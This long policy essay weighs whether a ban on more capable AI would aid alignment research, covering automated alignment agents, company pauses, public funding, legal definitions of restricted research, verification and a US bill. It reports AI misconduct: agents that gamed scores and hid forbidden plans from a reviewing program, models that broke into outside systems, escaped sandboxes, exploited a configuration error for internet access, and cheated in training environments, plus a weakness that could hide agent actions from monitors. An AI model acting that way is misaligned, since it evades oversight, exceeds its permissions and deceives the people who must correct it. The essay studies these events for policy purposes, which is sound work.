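For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents with a human idea did not help them. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the people received $150 an hour.

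The comparison favoured the agents, as the paper acknowledges. The people submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents kept revising theirs. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, which tends to overstate performance when results are noisy. The experiment shows that agents can search cheaply through many candidate fixes, not that they have better research judgement than people.

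In a more ambitious trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Developers would need something close to this to use each generation of AI to align the next. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 156 and 158, so we can learn little from the trial about aligning a system far more capable than its supervisor. The early version had also received some alignment training before the trial.

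These results are encouraging for supporters of a ban. Opus 4.8 already exists, and a ban on building more capable systems would not have to prevent anyone from using it. A modest public budget could pay for a few thousand such agents to keep testing fixes throughout a pause. The models the agents worked on were far below the frontier, and the fixes were still effective on somewhat larger models.

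Opponents can point out that capability research produced the agents. Had governments frozen AI at the level of GPT-4 in 2023, as in Belrose's example, alignment researchers would not have had Opus 4.8 to do this work. A freeze today might likewise leave them without agents that could work on harder problems. This is probably the best modern version of her argument, because it concerns who does the research as well as what they study.

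Its strength depends on whether better agents could be trusted with those harder problems. A program could score the tests for all ten problems in the study. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no test because they are new or used to be too minor to matter, so agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only in tasks that take days, which makes each attempt far longer than half an hour. The researchers therefore worry that automated alignment could advance more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

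The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in a few it tried to hide from the reviewing program that its plan was forbidden. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. The paper notes that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents trying harder could evade it more successfully.

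*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, describes a problem that would remain even if the agents were honest. Because so much alignment research is hard to check, agents could produce a convincing argument that the next system is safe, containing an error that neither they nor their human readers notice. The developers would then go ahead with false confidence. If that is the main danger, faster agents do not solve it and may make it worse by producing more than anybody can read. A pause could give people the time they would need to check the work.

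### What the companies did with their pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026, which provides a little direct evidence of how developers use a pause.

OpenAI's summer pause came after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided job by job what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the pause did not cover all research, training or products.

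Staff spent the stoppage strengthening the sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which models are trained and tested. They cut riskier jobs off from the internet and extended automatic monitoring to many more of them. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI moved safety and alignment experiments into the new environments first, which suggests that the stoppage had delayed some of them too.

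These were mostly gains in security, which limits the damage a model can do whether or not it is aligned. OpenAI also reported a gain in alignment. In a test based on the July incident, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, so the two-week pause can't explain much of the gain, although OpenAI did strengthen its alignment training during the pause. The test was also OpenAI's own and took place in a simulated setting.

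The September pause was even more about security. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, resuming both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, and staff patched the weaknesses and tightened the network. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI.

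Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for some of the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

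After the incidents with its Claude models, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models over the summer, briefly suspended its own tests, and halted training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape and alerts a person. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for review.

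An earlier stoppage at Anthropic probably did more for alignment. By spring, staff were producing training environments faster than they could check them for ways a model could cheat. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and had the environments' owners test and repair them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. Around the same time, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched from training models to working on safeguards.

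The experiment with the 80 faulty environments gives good reason to think that the April repairs made the models better behaved. It does not measure how much they helped, because its model trained only on environments chosen for their faults. Anthropic also admits that reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings and that other faulty environments were missed. Still, the freeze shows that a pause can directly help alignment when developers know what is broken and have been too busy to fix it.

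A ban lasting years would be very different. The companies chose which work to stop and restarted it when they were satisfied. Their staff had specific tasks to finish and new models on which to test the results. Five years into a legal ban, the newest model would be five years old, and only then might it become clear whether researchers had run out of useful things to learn from it. Some of them might have left by then for fields that were still advancing.

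Belrose's side can also conclude only so much from such short pauses. A company can patch a server in two weeks, but it can rarely develop and test a new way of supervising an AI system in that time. The companies mostly came back with better sandboxes, but that is weak evidence about what alignment researchers could do with five years.

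## Would public money produce the alignment research that is needed?

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic helped because people who knew the systems well stopped other work to fix them. A government that wanted alignment research done during a ban would need people like that. It would also be entering a field where the largest known sums come from a charity.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the charity committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its annual spending on alignment research is lower, because these totals include security and fieldbuilding, and because grantees spend some of the money later. For example, the $70 million or more that its staff recommended for Redwood Research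 has to last two years.

The best headcount is from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate starts from a list of organisations that its author said was incomplete, but it also includes people in technical safety who don't work on alignment.

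Capability spending is harder to count because a company's computing bill covers training, answering customers and safety experiments, and the total doesn't show how much went to capability. Olson (2026) looks at staffing instead in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. She roughly estimates that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and says that investment in their jobs looks like "a rounding error" beside the money for making systems more powerful.

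A rich country could easily afford to double spending on alignment research, but doubling the number of good researchers would be harder. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments are growing about sixfold in two years, while the technical workforce took three years to double.

### What governments have bought so far

The public programme closest to what the LessWrong proposer had in mind is the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project started with £15 million and had £27 million when it announced its first grants in February 2026. More than 800 applications came in from 42 countries. AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the strength of the team, then helped 101 applicants improve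 their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 of those 101. About one in thirteen of all applications succeeded, and the average grant was around £450,000.

AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the programme to research on how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try. The winners are taking varied approaches. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems. A Stanford group is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

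Some of the £27 million is private money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says that £5.6 million, about a fifth, comes from OpenAI, and lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the other backers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company wants to support ideas that people can pursue outside frontier companies.

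The grants are only nine months old, so it is too early to judge their results. AISI promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants. Several members of the team that ran the programme, including AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, are leaving to start a nonprofit called Resolution. It is unclear whether their departure is connected to the change of plan.

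Britain's other large programme has changed course. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI with mathematical guarantees that it was safe to use in settings such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine teams began work on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning part (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025), but dropped the plan late in 2025. It later cancelled the second call for applications, and since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on tools that let AI agents write provably correct software, chiefly for cybersecurity.

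According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the assumption that developers might not release high-risk models openly. Capability advanced faster than ARIA had projected, and the assumption proved false. The existing projects can run to completion, and one team has already interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and modelled it mathematically. That work may well help to get medicines delivered on time, but it is very different from the research needed to align a superintelligence.

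The funder was right to change course when it noticed a false assumption. But a multi-year research plan is hard to keep relevant when the technology changes every few months. A capability ban would help public funders because the systems that researchers set out to study would still be the most advanced when the grant ended.

The United States spends less on its nearest equivalent to AISI. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10 million. Both agencies mainly test models, so neither budget measures public spending on alignment research.

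### What money has trouble buying

The Alignment Project received more applications than there were full-time technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount. Many people want the funding, but experienced people are scarcer. Resolution says that one bottleneck to spending the available funds is a lack of experienced researchers who could join founding teams, and admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. It has no plans to train beginners who need a lot of mentoring. Coefficient Giving likewise says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a lack of staff time is the main limit on its own impact.

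If the number of experienced people is fixed in the short run, some of any extra money goes into bidding for them. That can still be worthwhile when it draws someone out of capability research. But according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, even with that grant the organisation won't match the shares that frontier companies offer, though it pays well above nonprofit and academic levels.

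Researchers also need computing power and access to models. Computing power is easier to buy. The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Access depends on the consent of the company that owns the model, and sometimes others may also have a say. Resolution expects companies to keep some of their best models from general use for long periods and to refuse to share them with outsiders who lack strong security. This is one of Resolution's reasons for being large, since a group of eighty can afford good security that would be expensive for a group of five. A government could require companies by law to provide such access, which might help outside researchers more than another £27 million in grants.

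Funders would also struggle to tell whether their money had worked. A funder of cancer research can count surviving patients. An alignment funder can count fixes for known failures, as Chen and colleagues did with their ten problems, but nobody has an agreed test for whether a method will still work on systems more capable than any that exist. For example, Coefficient Giving guarantees $108 million of its grant to Resolution and makes the other $52 million conditional on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. These conditions are sensible, but they measure the research's inputs. A good measure of its results would have been the obvious condition to use if one had existed.

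### What it costs to move a scientist

If experienced researchers are scarce, a government can try to attract them from other fields. The economist Kyle Myers has measured how much this costs in biomedicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets many scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls that set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Scientists can ignore these calls, so Myers could infer from their choices how much money it takes to get them to change direction.

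Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, used data on how much money each funding call offered, how closely each scientist's earlier publications matched the topic, and whether the scientist applied. A scientist who passes up a good chance at $3 million because the topic is slightly off must be very reluctant to change topics. From many such decisions, Myers estimated that a scientist would require roughly $4 million to change the content of their work by 30%, a shift that is common in the data. That is much more than NIH awards under any of its usual grants. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a "qualitatively small" change would require a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

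Whether researchers apply for a grant depends far more on how close they are to its topic than on its size. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call for proposals affects a researcher's chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also asked whether winning changed the work scientists did. Because better scientists win more often, he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

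*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that targeted funding calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the calls' extra cost.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to alignment. The average Alignment Project grant is worth about $600,000 at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, less than a sixth of Myers' $4 million, but hundreds of people applied. Perhaps they need less money to change direction, since a mathematician has no laboratory to refit and some applicants presumably care about the problem for its own sake. But many of them may not have been planning to change much. One of the Stanford researchers had already helped to develop the training method that their grant will test, and the economists will be using the economics they know.

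Paying experts to apply their existing tools is good value if alignment turns out to need those tools, but it is a poor way to get work on a problem for which nobody has the right tools yet. Myers complains that virtually no major funder pays scientists for the act of switching topics. A government could do this by offering a year's salary to a physicist or software engineer who wants to learn alignment, without requiring any papers at the end.

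### Money that carries the label

The critic in the LessWrong exchange feared that public money would shift from alignment to related subjects such as algorithmic bias. In Britain it has shifted mostly towards security.

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced a package of AI measures. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for cyber defence, and an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research. AISI gets 29% of the £415 million total, and an unknown part of its share will go to alignment research. AISI's first grant scheme had a similar emphasis, giving 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect the infrastructure and social systems in which people use AI.

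The government had good reasons for its funding decision. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Ministers can campaign much more easily on a threat that has already closed websites than on a deceptive system that nobody has built yet, so whenever safety money has several possible uses, the visible threat is likely to get most of it.

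Privately funded research also drifts away from what alignment needs. Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", nearly all of them experimental, because urgent work on the next model crowds out everything else. They have an interest in saying this, since they are raising money for the alternative, but some of them have worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and their explanation is believable.

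A funder can resist drift by the way it writes and manages grants. It can start by narrowly defining the research it will fund, as the Alignment Project does with its two problems. This excludes research on bias or hospital software, but not projects that address one of the two problems in name only, or methods that improve models' safety scores but mainly make them more capable, so someone with expertise has to read and judge the proposals.

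Expert programme managers can identify the alignment research that is needed and fund it quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. A typical grant there needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Funding research this quickly requires managers who can tell a deep idea from a merely impressive one, and they come from the same small pool as the researchers. When Irving's colleagues left AISI, the government lost some of the people best qualified to decide which alignment research to fund.

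The weakness of committees is that they tend to reject proposals that only one member likes. IFP, a science policy think tank, recommends trying "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer put a project forward for funding even if the others object. Golden tickets suit alignment because experts disagree about what the hard problem is. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that dividing existing research money better among researchers would raise scientific output as much as increasing total budgets by about 40%. They also find that it is difficult to predict which researchers should get more, so funders can't expect to achieve the whole gain.

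Prizes let a government fund research without choosing in advance who will succeed, but someone still has to judge the results. They would therefore work best for the mathematical side of alignment, where a referee can check a proof. *Resolution* mentions open conjectures in complexity theory that bear on understanding what knowledge models contain, and a government could offer a prize for each. Proving one would not by itself make any real system safe, because the theorems rest on assumptions that neural networks may not satisfy.

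For experimental work, a public agency could maintain shared test models with faults deliberately trained into them. Teams would try to find and remove the faults without knowing what they were, and a separate group would score the results. Such tests can expose methods that don't work, but they can't show that a method would work on faults nobody thought to plant. The agency could also pay people to replicate or attack published methods, which few scientists do for free. ARIA's new cybersecurity call already includes something like this, with one track for teams that build and verify critical components and another for teams that try to break them.

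According to AISI's *Grants*, its smaller Challenge Fund grants are paid monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones. This protects taxpayers but favours projects whose results researchers can predict. The usual remedy is longer grants. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) tested this by offering academics hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Young alignment researchers would presumably need secure jobs as well as longer grants before they risked years on an unpopular idea.

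### How a ban would change the funding

By the rough estimate in the earlier worked example, with 3 years left and no ban, doubling the pace of alignment research would raise the chance of success from 24% to 39%, the same gain as doubling the time. But doubling the budget might not double the pace. If the pace grows with the square root of spending, doubling the pace would take four times the budget.

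A ban could let the same public money buy more alignment research. Thousands of capability researchers would need other work, and Myers' finding about closeness suggests that they would be the cheapest people to redirect, since they already know how to train and take apart large models. Public salaries would be more attractive once frontier companies stopped bidding for the same skills. Chips that companies had reserved for training would also become available, at least where the law allowed their use. Alignment research might not need special permission to use them. Resolution, for example, plans to spend heavily on running existing models and on small and medium experiments, and explicitly rules out large training runs, so a compute threshold would hardly affect it.

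The same ban would also hurt the companies that now employ many alignment researchers and help fund others. OpenAI supplied a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. Resolution hopes for an "enormous influx" of donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who get rich when Anthropic goes public, but those donations would presumably shrink if both companies were forbidden to improve their main product. New public money might then only replace the funding lost to the ban.

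Suppose companies pay for 60% of alignment research and a ban makes them halve their spending. Total research then falls by 30%, and other funders would have to spend 75% more to make up the loss. In the worked example, a ten-year ban raises the chance of success to 56% if research keeps its present pace, to 50% if the pace is 30% lower during those ten years, and to 68% if public money and newly available researchers double the pace. The ban accounts for most of the gain in each case, but the chance of success varies by 18 percentage points depending on what happens to the funding.

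Which of these cases happens could depend on timing. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years. If a legislature passed a ban first and debated the research budget afterwards, many capability researchers would have found other work before alignment jobs were available. Funding that begins before a ban avoids this and is useful even if the ban never passes.

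The money would also have to last as long as the ban. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grants lapsed while they waited for renewal. Over a two-year period around the delay, they cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point, mostly by paying less to staff. A programme that loses its second round, as the Alignment Project apparently has, could lose people in the same way. During a ban, some of the people it lost would be former capability researchers with a strong interest in its repeal.

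Finally, a ban would give researchers much more reason to describe capability projects as alignment research. Today that description gains them a grant at most, but under a law that forbids capability research and exempts alignment research, it would make the project legal.

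## Can a law tell capability research from alignment research?

A law that exempts alignment research from a ban needs a test that officials can apply before anyone knows where a project will lead. The history of one technique suggests that such a test would be hard to devise.

### A safety method that became a product

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. Christiano and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, addressed this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and pick the one that looked more like a backflip. A separate network learned to predict these choices, and training rewarded the robot for whatever the network predicted people would prefer. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The researchers hoped that such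 methods would help keep the goals of AI systems in line with what people want.

This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI later applied it to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a very similar method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November. RLHF was a way to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made them much easier to sell, and the investment that followed paid for a great deal of capability research.

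An official who read the 2017 proposal for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would have had good reason to approve it as alignment research. Approving it may not have been a mistake, since companies might have found another way to make chatbots useful, and much of today's alignment training descends from RLHF. But the official could not have known either in 2017.

### Can a benchmark separate the two?

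One could try to replace the official's judgement with a measurement. Ren and colleagues (2024) took a step towards this in *Safetywashing*, which tests whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety mostly measure general capability. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce each model's scores to one number that captured as much of the variation between models as possible. Across the models, they calculated how closely this capability score correlated with scores on each safety benchmark.

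Scores on many safety benchmarks, including well-known tests of ethical knowledge and truthfulness, closely tracked general capability. If the correlation between two scores is 0.8, for example, one accounts for 64% (0.8²) of the variance in the other. A company could therefore train a larger model, watch its "safety" score rise, and announce progress on safety without having done any work on it, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Scores for social bias, however, had little to do with general capability, and more capable models scored as less safe on a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Ren and colleagues recommend defining safety research by goals that the data show can be separated from general capability.

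This rule works well for choosing benchmarks but poorly for deciding which experiments are legal, because a correlation across models does not show why a particular method works. Taller children tend to know more words because they are older, but teaching a child new words does not make the child taller. Similarly, a training method could make a model more truthful without making it more capable, even though truthfulness and capability usually rise together. A method aimed at a separate goal can also make models more capable. RLHF would probably have passed a test for separate goals in 2017, since doing what people want is different from being good at mathematics.

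### Five places to draw the line

In an imaginary paper on making models reason for longer, researchers use reinforcement learning to reward an existing model for working through hard problems in writing before it answers. The model then solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems, up from 40%. It also writes down more of its reasoning, so reviewers more often catch it cheating.

**By stated aim.** This paper could honestly be described as capability research or as research on supervising AI. Courts routinely judge people's intentions, often from their private messages, but that works best when an innocent person would have acted differently. Here, someone who cared only about supervision might have run the same experiment, so the paper's legality would depend mainly on how the writer of the abstract chose to describe it.

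A law could instead define capability research by its methods and ban specific techniques, such as using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Checking code for a technique is much easier than determining a researcher's motive. But banning reinforcement learning in general would also outlaw RLHF and much of alignment training. If the law banned only this paper's technique, another team could get some of the same improvement by training the model on written examples of long reasoning. The list of banned techniques would also need constant revision, because researchers are trying to invent new ones.

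A law could classify research by its result. Officials would test a model before and after an experiment and forbid the work if, say, the model's mathematics score rose by 20 points. But nobody knows the score until the experiment is over, so a researcher could break the law unintentionally, and the team would already know how to repeat the result. A test of results makes more sense as a condition for publishing a method or releasing a model. Even then, it would count against an alignment method that also made models more capable, as successors to RLHF might.

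**By scale.** Computing power is easier to count, but much capability research needs little of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett into the algorithmic innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform that many in about 35 hours. The reasoning paper could easily fall below any limit that universities would tolerate.

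Researchers could publish a result from a small experiment, but a limit on scale would still bar them from testing whether it held for a frontier model. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher points to evidence that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the amount of compute.

The law would also have to count computing power used after a model's first training run, since that is when developers usually teach it to reason for longer. California's definition of a frontier model, reproduced by Counsel Stack, adds any later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further for some purpose) to the original total. This closes a loophole, but it also puts a very small alignment experiment on a large model in the same class as the model itself.

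A licensing board could read the proposal, question the researchers and approve the work on condition that they keep the training method secret, much as some governments review experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The board could consider the work's aim, method, expected result and scale together, and revise its judgments as the field changed. But it would need members who understand the research, and few people do.

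Even a good board would approve a lot of capability research if most applicants were disguising it as alignment research. Suppose 900 capability projects and 100 alignment projects apply for the exemption, and the board judges 90% of each kind correctly. It would approve 90 alignment projects and 90 capability projects, so half of the approved projects would be capability research. The ban would still block 810 capability projects. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage the other 90 could do.

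A board seems the least bad of these options for large projects, because it can treat RLHF differently from a cheaper way to train a frontier model. But it's a very bad option for small projects, because a doctoral student who wants to retrain a small open model on a single chip shouldn't have to wait three months for a hearing.

### MIRI's categories

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines several of these approaches. It restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

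The first reason covers general work on making AI more capable, and might also cover research into better AI chips. The second covers, for example, methods for training a model across many scattered sites. Inspectors rely on finding large groups of chips, so these methods would help people hide training even if they don't make any model more capable. This part of the restriction is easier to draft than the rest because officials can describe the technique they want to forbid without needing to know why anyone is studying it.

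Under the draft, governments would forbid "banned" research and allow "controlled" research under monitoring. The reasoning paper would be a strong candidate for a ban, though a government might allow a version that studied how to read a model's reasoning without improving it. An international technical body would coordinate the restrictions, which could expand over time.

MIRI's drafters answer part of the LessWrong critic's complaint by explaining why each kind of research is dangerous and who would administer the rules. They also pair the restrictions with limits on large training runs, so that the rules do not depend entirely on the definition of research. But categories such as "frontier AI research" still leave the hardest cases to the technical body, and a scientist could not reliably tell from those words whether the 2017 backflip experiment would have been legal.

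### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, discusses how governments could verify compliance with such restrictions but does not settle what the restrictions should cover. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups who continue because they believe in the work. He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranks them within each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks.

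| Target | Number of mechanisms | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers |
| Organisations known to have the skills for forbidden research | 12 | AI-assisted review of their code |
| Chips declared to inspectors | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research |

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to detect covert projects, because somebody has to do the research, and that person may object to it or want a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. He ranks intelligence agencies second, but concedes that AI research is harder to spot than past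 weapons programmes, because its only conspicuous inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

Known companies are easier to watch. An AI reviewer would screen all their code and perhaps their experiment logs, and pass on only what was relevant to compliance, so that inspectors wouldn't have to see trade secrets. Somebody would have to make sure that the review ran every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewer. The reviewer itself might also try to sabotage the process. The law is meant to give people time to learn how to trust AI systems, but it would depend on one before they had learned. Human auditors are the second-best option. Nuclear power offers a precedent, since the US regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978.

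Other mechanisms have a mixed record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections that the inspected country can't refuse, but no member has ever done so. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher would treat even a weak signal as a reason to investigate further. He also says some of the 28 mechanisms aren't ready to use, and some may prove undesirable after further study.

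The number of people to monitor is manageable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people in total have the relevant skills. He guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mostly because individuals and investors tend to obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion, 10% of the effort would take ten years to achieve what now takes one. If progress depended on the square root of effort, as in the earlier illustration about funding, it would take a little over three years. Scher calls his figure speculative, and automation could invalidate it, because AIs that do research are easy to copy and hard to detect, especially if they can run on ordinary computers. Monitoring them closely would, however, raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

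Verification can't fix a bad definition of restricted research. In Scher's example, the automated reviewer reports that some code "implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". But RLHF was a novel training algorithm, and so were many of the fixes that Chen and colleagues' AI agents devised for deception and sycophancy. A reviewer applying that definition would flag the reasoning paper, but also much of the alignment research that the ban was supposed to make time for.

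### The bill before Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the most ambitious attempt to write this distinction into American law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would permanently forbid superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The bill's main definition changed within weeks. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That definition could have covered a product already on the market. OpenAI released Astra on the day they announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders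 floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The version they introduced on 23 September is narrower. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a domain and how to measure human performance in it. President Trump has meanwhile made the terms more confusing. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations, the day before the sponsors introduced the bill, that American government documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

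The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first, which Reason quotes, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. These tests apply to what a system can do, regardless of why someone built it.

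The pause is based on scale and applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. The Standard reports that, until the department is fully staffed and has issued safety rules, the bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or deploying one that is not already released. After that, the bill would work more like a licensing scheme. Companies would need authorisation to develop qualifying models and approval to deploy them, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. The department could also order a dangerous system to be modified, disconnected from the internet or made inoperable.

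Company decision-makers and independent individuals who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and some offenders could be banned from the AI industry for 10 years. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, and could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

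### Would the pause stop alignment experiments?

The pause would stop some of the most useful alignment experiments. Neither the sponsors' one-page summary nor their press release mentions an exemption for alignment research, and as The Standard describes it, the pause covers retraining a covered model for any purpose. The experiments from earlier sections illustrate the effect, assuming that Anthropic's recent models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

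| Experiment | Under the pause |
|---|---|
| Reading the internal workings of a released frontier model | Allowed, though changing its internal signals during a test might count as modifying it |
| Training fixes into open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters | Allowed, because the models are small |
| Retraining a frontier model on 80 faulty tasks to see whether cheating spreads | Forbidden |
| Having Claude Sonnet 5 create alignment training data for an early Opus 4.8 | Forbidden |
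| Retraining a released model to remove a newly discovered fault | Forbidden |

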